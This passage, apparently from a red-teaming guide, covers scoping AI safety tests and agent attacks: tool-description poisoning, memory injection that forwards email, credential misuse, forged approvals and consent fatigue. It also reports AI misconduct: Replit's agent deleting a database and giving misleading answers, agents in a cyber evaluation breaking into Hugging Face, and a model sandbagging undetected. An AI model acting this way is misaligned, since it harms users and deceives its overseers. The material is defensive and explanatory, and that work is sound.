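*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and researchers. A working group open to anyone chose the benchmark's twelve hazards by consensus.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
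| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual | Specialised advice on elections, money, health or law; sexual content |

The first two groups are meant as a minimum for every general-purpose chatbot, while users of the standard can switch off a contextual hazard that doesn't matter in their product. For most crimes, a model may describe the subject but must not enable, encourage or endorse the act. For example, it may explain that some slug pellets are toxic to dogs, but it may not help plan a poisoning. The standard counts unlawful violence toward animals as a violent crime and fraud as a nonviolent one.

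*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) took its categories from eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read the policies line by line and recorded each risk by hand, because a language model might have invented categories. They found 314 categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four. The list is less detailed than it looks, since 132 of the categories come from combining types of privacy violation with types of data, and types of discrimination with protected characteristics. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses these categories to build a safety benchmark.

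The policies behind AIR 2024 differ in which risks they name. Every company prohibited harassment and privacy violations, but only Stability AI, which makes image generators, named non-consensual nudity. No company mentioned harm to workers' rights, although a US executive order of the time did. Subverting state authority appeared mainly in Chinese regulations and company policies. The researchers regard enforcement of some such rules as censorship, so adding more risks to a list does not always improve it.

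Category labels can also mislead. In AIR 2024, only DeepSeek and Baidu had policies that fell under "fraudulent schemes", but OpenAI's policies also covered fraud-related risks, which the taxonomy puts elsewhere. AIR 2024 and AILuminate also cover persuasion differently. AIR 2024 has whole groups for deception and manipulation, while AILuminate has no category for political manipulation and covers elections mainly as a subject on which chatbots give unreliable advice. A team that took its topics only from AILuminate would test for scams but could easily miss propaganda.

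AILuminate's official test has 1,000 English prompts for each hazard. They imitate two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user: one who asks directly, and one who knows simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The test doesn't imitate experts who revise an attack after each refusal, and every conversation ends after one reply. Ghosh and colleagues say they designed their categories to classify content, not to assess the risk of actual harm. A bad score shows that a model wrote something it shouldn't have, but the text might be useless to a criminal.

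### From a policy line to a test

The shop's supplier might forbid customers to use its model for fraud. A tester can't do much with that rule until someone specifies who would commit the fraud and what they would need from the model.

| Step | What the team decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The harm to a third party | A swindler takes deposits for garden work and never does it |
| Actor | Skill and resources | One person with €200, two weeks, no technical training and poor Polish, who targets Polish speakers |
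| Task | Something the actor needs done and finds difficult | Holding believable written conversations in Polish |
| Comparison | What the actor could do without the model | The same task with a search engine and a translation program |
| Threshold | The difference that would cause concern | Twice as many volunteers in a study agree to pay an invented deposit |

The actor matters because a gang with its own Polish speakers would gain much less from the model. The task tested should be the one that holds the actor back. If the swindler writes Polish well enough but can't receive money without revealing their name, a test of the model's Polish will exaggerate the danger.

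The comparison measures *uplift*, or how much better the actor does with the model than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving the model to one group of people and only the ordinary tools to another. This takes many participants. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, a study needs about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Many teams will have to ask experts to score the model's output instead, which is cheaper but doesn't show whether a beginner could use it.

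The team should base the threshold on the actor's results, because a model can help by increasing volume as well as quality. A swindler who writes to ten people a day and fools 2% of them finds a victim every five days. An automated system that writes to 1,000 people a day and fools only 1% finds ten a day. The team should also set the threshold before it sees the test results, so that pressure to defend a launch doesn't influence the choice.

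### Persuasion measured against skilled people

Researchers can't defraud real people to test how well a model does it, but they can legally measure persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI system.

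| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI system increased it by about 21 pence.

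The table also shows that the gain from using a model depends on the comparison. An actor who persuades no better than a random online worker would gain about 8 points by having the model do the persuading. One who could already hire canvassers would gain about 6, and would save their wages, which were £140 an hour in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI replaces a human persuader, not how much it improves one. That measure suits fraud by text message, but it wouldn't suit a task such as laboratory work, where a person still has to carry out the advice.

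The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, whether or not they were accurate, and participants were bad at noticing false ones, so a swindler could benefit from using such a system. Capping the length and speed of replies could change a test's result, so testers should use the real product's limits.

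Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. After five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. This decay matters a great deal for a political campaign that starts months before an election, but hardly at all for fraud, because the victim only has to believe the story until the money has gone.

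The participants were paid to take part in conversations that typically lasted about ten minutes or more. Most people would probably stop replying to a stranger who wanted a deposit, so the results don't predict how many victims a scammer would find. They also don't show what an actor could do with stolen customer records. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether AI persuades better when it tailors messages to the individual. A team worried about such records should treat someone who has them as a separate actor.

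### What a model can do and what it will do

A *capability test* measures what a model could do for an attacker without safeguards. A *safeguard test* measures whether the refusals, filters and account checks in the finished product hold. Suppose testers give a model 100 fraud tasks, and it refuses 90 and completes nine of the other ten. The product helped with 9% of the tasks, but the model completed 90% of those it attempted, so reporting its capability as 9% would greatly understate it.

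OpenAI published both kinds of result for its GPT-6 Astra model. The capability figures in *Path to Astra* (2026) come from a version with expanded access for defensive security work, not the default product. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 flaws made public more recently.

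In a separate test of safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, however. An attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring, so 91.5% is not the share of attacks that the whole product stops.

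The two kinds of test need different access. For a capability test, the team needs a model that doesn't refuse, good tools, and people who know how to get the best out of the model. Even then, the score is a minimum, since someone with better tools might get more. The model could also deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to. Capability tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI describes an earlier incident in which agents running a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented this.

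A safeguard test needs to use the product that an attacker would get, which may depend on the account. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. A red team that sends hundreds of attacks from one account may be flagged, and then measure stronger protection than a new customer would meet. The team should spread its attempts over new accounts, or ask the supplier which rules apply to the test accounts.

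A scope has to specify which kind of test it means, because capability tests and safeguard tests measure different things. Capability matters most when attackers can remove the safeguards, as they can with a model that anyone may download. The garden shop rents its model, so it can leave capability tests to the supplier and test the safeguards in its own assistant. It shouldn't assume that the supplier's refusal rate still applies, since the assistant might refuse less often if its system prompt tells it to answer every pesticide question in full.

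### Thresholds for severe harm

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for the worst kinds of misuse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks, mostly in their 2025 versions. Their common starting point is the capability threshold, a level of ability that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework as Astra approached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September the company announced that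 Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

A model can meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Both assume the user has almost no skill, so a test in which an expert guides the model through each step would not show that the model meets the threshold.

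Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that version, describes the framework's critical levels as the points where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The company assesses the inherent risk first, then adds safeguards and assesses the residual risk. This roughly matches testing a model's capabilities and then its safeguards. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement of the framework to add "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

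Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the third version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to a set level of protection once a model reaches the policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but it only recommends that the industry provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anyone who borrows a threshold from this policy should check whether it is a commitment or a recommendation.

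OpenAI's and Google's frameworks treat persuasion differently. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI once treated mass manipulation as a possible critical risk but dropped it in 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now handles persuasion through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google added a category for manipulation later that year. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the category, which covers models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings.

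The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues partly support each company's position. AI systems were more persuasive than professionals, which is a reason to track the ability, but a single conversation had little effect on opinions months later. The experiments did not include repeated conversations with the same system over several months, which would be a better test of Google's concern.

Ordinary fraud falls below all of these thresholds, so the garden shop should take its topics from its supplier's usage policy. A scope that relies on OpenAI's thresholds should name the document it means. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal compliance, and the company notes that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

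### Does help count if it is available elsewhere?

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Some developers and researchers think only this added risk should count. If a search engine shows within seconds that a slug killer is toxic to dogs, an assistant doesn't protect dogs by refusing to confirm it. OpenAI's framework reflects this view. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company treats a capability as relevant only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm is novel. The AILuminate rules likewise let a model repeat general common knowledge, as a search engine would, unless the user shows malicious intent.

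Critics can reply that scattered facts are not the same as a plan. Ghosh and colleagues agree, and their rules forbid a model from combining available information into a plan for a crime. They also want models to avoid some material that is already online, such as bomb recipes.

Another objection is that the baseline for comparison can rise with each release. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each model makes swindlers 10% more successful than the one before. Every developer can show that its model adds little to what is already available, but by the fifth release swindlers are 61% more successful than they were at the start.

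The opposite view is that all help counts, because the victim suffers the same harm wherever the culprit got the information. But this standard would stop the garden shop's assistant from reading out the warning on a packet. It also gives a team no way to treat a fact from a product label as less serious than a plan no beginner could have made.

Much of this dispute is about what the comparison group may use, so a team can run the test with two comparison groups. One has no AI tools, and the other has the best models available on a stated date. The first comparison stays the same as new models come out. The second shows whether a refusal by this model would make much difference today. For severe harm, the first should probably decide whether the model needs safeguards, since under the second every developer could argue that other developers' models already provide the same help.

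### The cost of refusing legitimate users

Refusals also affect people with good reasons to ask, who are usually the large majority. Suppose the garden shop's assistant receives 10,000 questions about poisons, ten of them malicious. A filter that blocks 90% of the malicious questions and only 2% of the others will block nine malicious questions and about 200 legitimate ones.

In cybersecurity, defenders need much the same help as attackers. OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, but it initially restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to security. However, OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

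A red team that counts only harmful answers will give a perfect score to an assistant that refuses everything. At the garden shop, the question "Which slug pellets are poisonous to dogs?" might come from the neighbour or from a dog owner who has just found a chewed packet. The team can pair each malicious request with the most similar innocent one and report how often the assistant helps with each kind. If the dog owner gets a refusal that doesn't mention a vet, that should count as a failure.

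## Attacks on agents through tools, memory and other agents

An agent acts on its own output, so it may have sent an email or deleted a file before anyone reads that output. A person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can still check it before acting, as a dog owner might by calling a vet.

The harm from a successful attack depends largely on the agent's permissions. Suppose a planted instruction works on the garden shop's assistant five times a day. If the refund function can pay only the logged-in customer, and no more than the €40 their order cost, the shop loses at most about €200 a day. If the function can pay any amount to any account, one success could empty the shop's bank account, even though the model and the success rate are the same.

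The team should therefore test permissions separately from the model. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending invented tool calls directly to the software that checks them. If that software accepts a €4,000 refund on a €40 order, the shop has a problem even if the model resists injection well. A limit that exists only in the system prompt would not stop the call.

### Tool descriptions and tool results

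A model gets information about what its tools do from short written descriptions that the software adds to its input. Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that makes it easy to install tools written by strangers.

A developer at the garden shop might install a free frost-forecast tool whose author later changes its description to require the customer's full address in every request. If a customer then asks when to plant out her tomatoes, the model calls the tool with her address, and the author's server records it without anyone noticing, because the forecast is correct.

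The attacker has changed only text, so a scanner that looks for harmful code would probably find nothing. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) warns that a malicious tool server can also override the behaviour of trusted ones. The team should read the description of every installed tool and check whether the tool's author can change it without the shop's approval.

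Attackers can also reach an agent through tool results, even when the tool itself is not malicious, as with the courier's notes in the order lookup. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack in which a tool for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, returned text suggesting follow-up actions. The agent treated these as the next steps of its task and carried them out with its own permissions.

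### Persistent memory

Some agents save notes for later sessions, so one successful injection can affect their behaviour for weeks. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues tested this at Microsoft on an email assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and decided for itself what to remember. The attacker sent it one ordinary-looking email with an instruction to forward future correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The researchers then sent 30 test emails, ten of which concerned code and needed a reply.

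The attack worked for four of the ten. It failed for the others because the assistant didn't check its memory before replying. When the researchers changed the system prompt to encourage the assistant to check its memory every time, the success rate rose to over 80%.

A developer might easily make the same change to improve the assistant's answers. If a team had tested the first version and recorded the attack as weak, that result would then be outdated, even though nobody had changed the security settings.

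The percentages are less useful, because four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%, and GPT-4o is an old model. But for the attack to work on a newer system, the assistant must still store the instruction, retrieve it and obey it. A team can measure each of these three stages separately.

The poisoned assistant handled unrelated emails normally, so a general performance test would not have exposed the problem. When the attacker used a simple instruction to forward emails, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, but a reworded instruction made the behaviour much harder to notice. Testers should therefore try several wordings. They should also plant the instruction in one session, look for its effects in another, and clear the memory afterwards.

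### Delegated credentials

An agent usually acts with somebody else's authority, such as an employee's login or a key to another service. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant holds a key that can change the settings of a company's GitHub projects. It hands part of a job to a second agent and passes on the key with the rest of the text. An attacker who can reach only the second agent asks it to make a private project public, and it does so with the inherited key. Security specialists call such an agent a *confused deputy*, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

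The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, covers this kind of failure. In one test, the team gives an agent a task that needs extra permissions, tries to use them for something unrelated, and then checks whether the agent loses them when the task ends. At the garden shop, testers might give the office assistant access to the payroll for one report, then ask it for a colleague's salary the next day.

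### Messages between agents

Suppose the shop replaces its office assistant with three agents. The first reads suppliers' emails, the second orders stock and the third pays invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's email cause the first agent to report that the manager has approved an order for 4,000 bags of compost. The second agent places the order, and the third pays the supplier's invoice because it matches the order.

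Testing the paying agent with hostile emails would not reveal this attack, because only the first agent read anything from outside. Testers could instead send a false approval directly to the ordering agent and see whether it checks the manager's records. Microsoft's 2026 update calls the general problem *inter-agent trust escalation*, in which an agent claims an identity or permission and the coordinating agent doesn't verify it.

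Bryan and colleagues also describe attacks that add agents to a system. An attacker might give a new agent the same name as the existing security agent, so that the system sends its checks to the impostor. An attacker might instead add ten agents to a system that decides by vote. These attacks require a way to add agents, which the shop's customers and suppliers probably lack, while the false approval requires only an email.

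### Approval steps that wear down

In a year of tests on working agent systems, the failure that Microsoft's red team exploited most consistently was the bypass of human approval, a defence that asks a person to approve risky actions. Microsoft gives no counts, so other teams can't use the finding to estimate how often their own approval steps would fail.

One method is to cause *consent fatigue*. An employee at the garden shop normally approves 60 harmless emails a day. A planted document makes the office assistant ask her to approve 40 more in ten minutes. By the time she reaches the one that would send out the customer list, she is clicking "yes" without reading.

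Approval can fail in other ways. The request may ask whether to send an email without showing the recipient or contents. The agent may write a misleading description of its action, so Microsoft recommends generating the request from the actual tool call. An attacker can divide a harmful action into steps that each look harmless.

In some systems, the model determines when to request approval. If it does so for 98% of risky actions, about two of every 100 will skip approval. Ordinary software can trigger the request every time.

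A tester who knows an attack is coming will read each request carefully, which makes the approval step look better than it is. A more realistic test would use employees with their normal workload, on a copy of the system that can't send real emails. The team could spread 20 bad requests over several days and count how many the employees approve.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a quick way to tell whether an attacker could use injection to steal data. The team checks whether an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. It can do this from the system map without running an attack. If any of the three conditions is missing, an attacker cannot steal data this way.

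The last condition needs the most care, because even a link that the agent offers the user can carry data out. Willison listed 17 such attacks since April 2023, on products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data left. Users can also create the combination by installing several tools, or even one. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read issues that an attacker had posted, look at private projects and publish proposed changes.

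The check covers only data theft. For other damage, such as a false refund, the team has to ask whether untrusted content can influence any action that matters.

The team can also wrongly rule out theft if it checks each session or agent separately. An agent might browse the web on Monday without access to private data, save a planted instruction, and handle customers' addresses on Wednesday. Wednesday's session meets all three conditions only if the team counts the agent's memory as untrusted content. The conditions can also be split between agents, as when one reads suppliers' emails and another holds the customer list. The team should therefore check together all sessions and agents that can pass information to each other.

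### Three published lists for agents

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December, with input from more than 100 experts.

| Risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's task with the attacker's | A request to summarise emails ends with the agent sending them to an outsider |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | An agent that should delete "old" items deletes valid records |
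| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acquires or passes on too much authority | The second agent inherits the GitHub key |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, prompt or agent is malicious or altered | The frost-forecast tool |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | An agent runs a script from an attacker's web page |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted information influences later work | Microsoft's email assistant |
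| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | An impostor registers with a copy of a real agent's description |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through several agents | A false alarm makes security agents shut down a network |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People trust an agent's confident claims too much | A clerk approves a fraudulent payment that the agent "verified" |
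| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts independently | A coding agent deletes a company's live database |

The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), cites real cases for six of the ten risks. It cites none for the third, seventh, eighth or ninth, so the evidence for those four is less specific, though Microsoft's later finding about human approval supports including the ninth.

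Sotiropoulos also suggests focusing on different risks for different kinds of agent. For an assistant from an outside vendor, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, he selects goal hijack, memory poisoning and human trust. For a company's own team of agents, he selects communication, cascading failures, memory, privileges and rogue agents. The second list omits goal hijack, but a team of agents that reads suppliers' emails still needs a test for it.

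The Cloud Security Alliance's guide, produced with the OWASP AI Exchange, gives test steps for twelve threat categories. Many overlap with OWASP's risks, but two deserve separate attention. "Checker-out-of-the-loop" covers whether warning of a problem reaches a person or monitoring program in time for them to intervene. A tester might suppress an alert, or leave one unanswered and see whether the system escalates it. "Agent untraceability" covers whether the logs show which agent did what, and on whose authority.

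Huang (2025), the guide's lead author, explains that it leaves out threat modelling, risk ranking and most advice on fixes. A team that starts with the guide will therefore have plenty of tests but no method for choosing among them.

Microsoft's taxonomy is the broadest. According to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the company drew on its own red teaming, reviews by its staff and interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates problems unique to agents from older ones that agents make worse. Of its 27 entries, 11 are about safety. In one of these, a scheduling agent gives American staff better working hours than their colleagues elsewhere. In another, a company lets an agent keep its accounts until nobody there knows how to do it.

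Microsoft added seven categories in June 2026. One is the disclosure of an agent's capabilities, such as the names of its tools or the conditions that make it ask for approval. Red teamers often obtained these details just by asking, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on them. The garden shop might therefore treat a leaked list of tools as more serious than a leaked instruction to sound friendly.

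### New entries from the OpenClaw incidents

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can carry out tasks without continuous human supervision. According to Microsoft, a security audit soon after its launch in January 2026 found 512 vulnerabilities. More than 1,800 exposed installations leaked keys and other credentials within a week, and 336 of the add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace were malicious.

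MITRE published an investigation of OpenClaw incidents on 9 February. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) explains that the researchers matched the incidents to ATLAS, mapped the sequence of each attack and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers relied on. As the title indicates, some of the techniques were new.

Chokepoints can save a red team time. If four attacks all begin with a user installing an unreviewed add-on, testing the installation process covers the first step of all four. But the evidence comes from one product with an open marketplace. The garden shop would learn less from that evidence if only two developers could install tools and they reviewed each one.

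A real attack led to another ATLAS entry at about the same time. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, contributed a case study of SesameOp, malware that received its commands through an OpenAI service for building assistants. Its traffic blended in with legitimate use of AI. The case inspired the technique "AI Service API" in the first ATLAS update of 2026. Zenity also contributed techniques for using an agent's tools to steal credentials or destroy data, and for luring web-browsing agents into harmful clicks. A team that uses a 2025 copy of ATLAS will miss these entries.

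### Failures without an attacker

An agent can do the same kinds of damage while carrying out an honest request. Bryan and colleagues imagine a user who is discussing one record in a database and asks the agent to "get rid of it". The agent deletes the whole table. In another scenario, an agent has to add entries to a nearly full database, so it deletes the existing ones to make room. In a third, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent fires the employee.

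Sotiropoulos reports that Replit's coding agent similarly invented a maintenance task and deleted a live database. According to Replit's chief executive, the agent then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. OWASP's list puts this case under rogue agents, a category that also includes agents compromised by an attacker. A team that tests this category only by attacking the agent would miss failures like this one.

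Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to exceed its authority. If an agent has a 1% chance of doing so at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

### Teams of agents that check less

An agent can also fail by not acting on a visible danger. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and the instructions stated that a missed case would be fatal.

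The agents had two goals, which the researchers had made incompatible: finding at least 95% of the sepsis cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Finding 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which costs an average of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients, half of those with sepsis, so the agents had to choose between saving more lives and keeping to the budget.

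Each team had eight coding agents and a project manager that divided the work into eight parts. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did, a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and only about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

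Diffusion of responsibility accounted for much of the gap. Agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the whole system. When they did see a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Neither reviewing each other's work nor a group chat reliably helped. The only fix that worked reliably on the sepsis task was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead who had the power to change any part of the program.

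All five models came from Anthropic, and the researchers forced a trade-off that many real tasks don't involve. The gap also varied unpredictably. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so a company could not have predicted how a team of agents would behave by testing a single agent.

### Why these failures need their own objectives

An attack success rate can't measure these failures, because they don't involve an attacker. A team needs ordinary tasks that give an agent a reason to exceed its authority or an opportunity to ignore a danger. It has to test for both failures, since the remedies can conflict. For example, the coding agents in the sepsis study mostly kept to their assigned parts, which is what a developer would want after an incident like Replit's.

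The garden shop could test for excess by asking an agent to add product photos to a test server that is almost full. The team would list the permitted changes beforehand and count every run in which the agent made any other change. It would compare the files before and after, since the agent's report might be wrong.

To test for neglect, the team could plant a fault that appears only when two agents' work is combined. For example, one agent might record weedkiller doses in millilitres while another displays them as teaspoons. The team would count the runs in which any agent corrects or reports the fault, then give the whole job to a single agent for comparison.

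## Ranking risks and writing test objectives

The garden shop's team now has a list of risks that apply to its assistant and a list of attacks that could cause them. If the team has ten working days for testing, it has to decide which risks to test in that time. Teams usually weigh how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much time or money the test would take.

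Likelihood depends on how often someone tries an attack and how often the attack works. The exercise is meant to measure the second, so the team can only guess at it beforehand. The OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to assume that attackers know the published attacks, which makes likelihood high wherever an attacker can type directly into the system. For an indirect injection, likelihood depends on whether the attacker can discover the route and change the data unnoticed.

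Reversibility deserves separate attention because harms of similar size can differ in whether they can be repaired. The shop can correct a wrong price within the hour, but it can't take back an address that an outsider has copied. For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange also considers how much the agent can do alone, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, and whether it can spread to other agents.

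The time each test takes can change the order. Suppose one risk would cost the shop €10,000 a year and takes eight days to test, while two others would cost €7,000 a year each and take four days each. If each test is equally likely to lead to a fix, the eight days are better spent on the two smaller risks. The team should also ask what it would do with each result. If the shop is going to cap refunds at the value of the order anyway, an hour spent checking the cap is more useful than two days spent trying to get the model to exceed it.

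### Likelihood times impact

In the most common scoring method, a team rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers. A *risk matrix* shows the same ratings as a grid, usually with green, yellow and red cells. Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to get timely results in a facilitated workshop, but warns that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings.

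The ratings are *ordinal*, so a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high. Suppose each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. Out-of-date prices get a 5 for likelihood and a 1 for impact, which multiply to a score of 5. Fraudulent refunds get a 2 and a 3, so they score 6 and rank higher. But the prices are the larger risk by a factor of ten, because their ratings add up to 6 and those of the refunds add up to 5. On scales like these, the team should add the ratings instead of multiplying them.

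Cox (2008) observed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that many organisations had adopted risk matrices, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. According to Talbot's summary of the article, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. When the more likely risks are also the less severe ones, a matrix can do worse than chance.

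A small matrix can show this. Suppose the shop rates a likelihood as "high" if it is above 50% a year and a loss as "high" if it is above €50,000.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent refunds | 60% | €15,000 | €9,000 | High and low: medium |
| Leaked addresses | 40% | €35,000 | €14,000 | Low and low: low |
| Dangerous advice | 10% | €65,000 | €6,500 | Low and high: medium |

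The matrix ranks the largest risk lowest. The three risks lie on a straight line, on which the loss falls by €10,000 for every ten-percentage-point increase in likelihood. Any risk on this line rated "low" has a larger expected loss than any rated "medium", so a team would rank two such risks correctly more often by tossing a coin than by using the matrix.

*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* points out that in assessments of terrorism, the least likely events often do the most damage. AI systems probably have a similar pattern. An assistant may give slightly wrong answers every day but leak a customer database once in ten years, if ever.

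*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ordinal ratings with ranges of real values, ratio scales and probability distributions. On a ratio scale, 4 is twice 2, so multiplication makes sense. With a range, the team would write "between one and ten times a year" instead of "likelihood 3", and the width of the range would show how unsure it is. A team that can't estimate at all won't gain much, since invented numbers are no better than invented ratings, although "ten times a year" is easier to challenge than a 3.

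A smaller fix is to redraw the matrix. Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version whose cells get larger as the risk increases, which the UK used in its 2020 National Risk Register. In a study, people using it answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. The redesign helps readers, but that leaves too many errors for a matrix to be safe for choosing between risks of similar size. A team can reasonably use one to discard the obviously minor risks, then estimate the rest in numbers.

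### OWASP's scoring system for agents

Security teams often rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. Giguere, in *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, argues that CVSS works poorly for agents because they act and improvise. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) therefore adds an Agentic AI Risk Score, which measures how much an agent's properties amplify a flaw. *Decoding the Future of AI Security* lists autonomy, goal manipulation and connections between several agents among the additional factors AIVSS measures.

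*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool based on the system, combines a CVSS score with ten factors, which the user marks as present, absent or unsure. According to the tool, CVSS scores are themselves ordinal, so the distance from 2.0 to 5.0 is not the same as that from 4.0 to 7.0. The tool therefore sorts flaws and groups them into bins instead of doing arithmetic with the scores. A team that averages AIVSS scores in its own spreadsheet would reintroduce Cox's problem.

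OWASP intends the scores to help organizations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. They are probably most useful for comparing flaws a team has already found, but before the test the team doesn't know which flaws exist. It also isn't obvious how a system for scoring security flaws would cover a user's mistake, such as a father misspelling the name of a berry his toddler has eaten.

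### From a risk scenario to an attack

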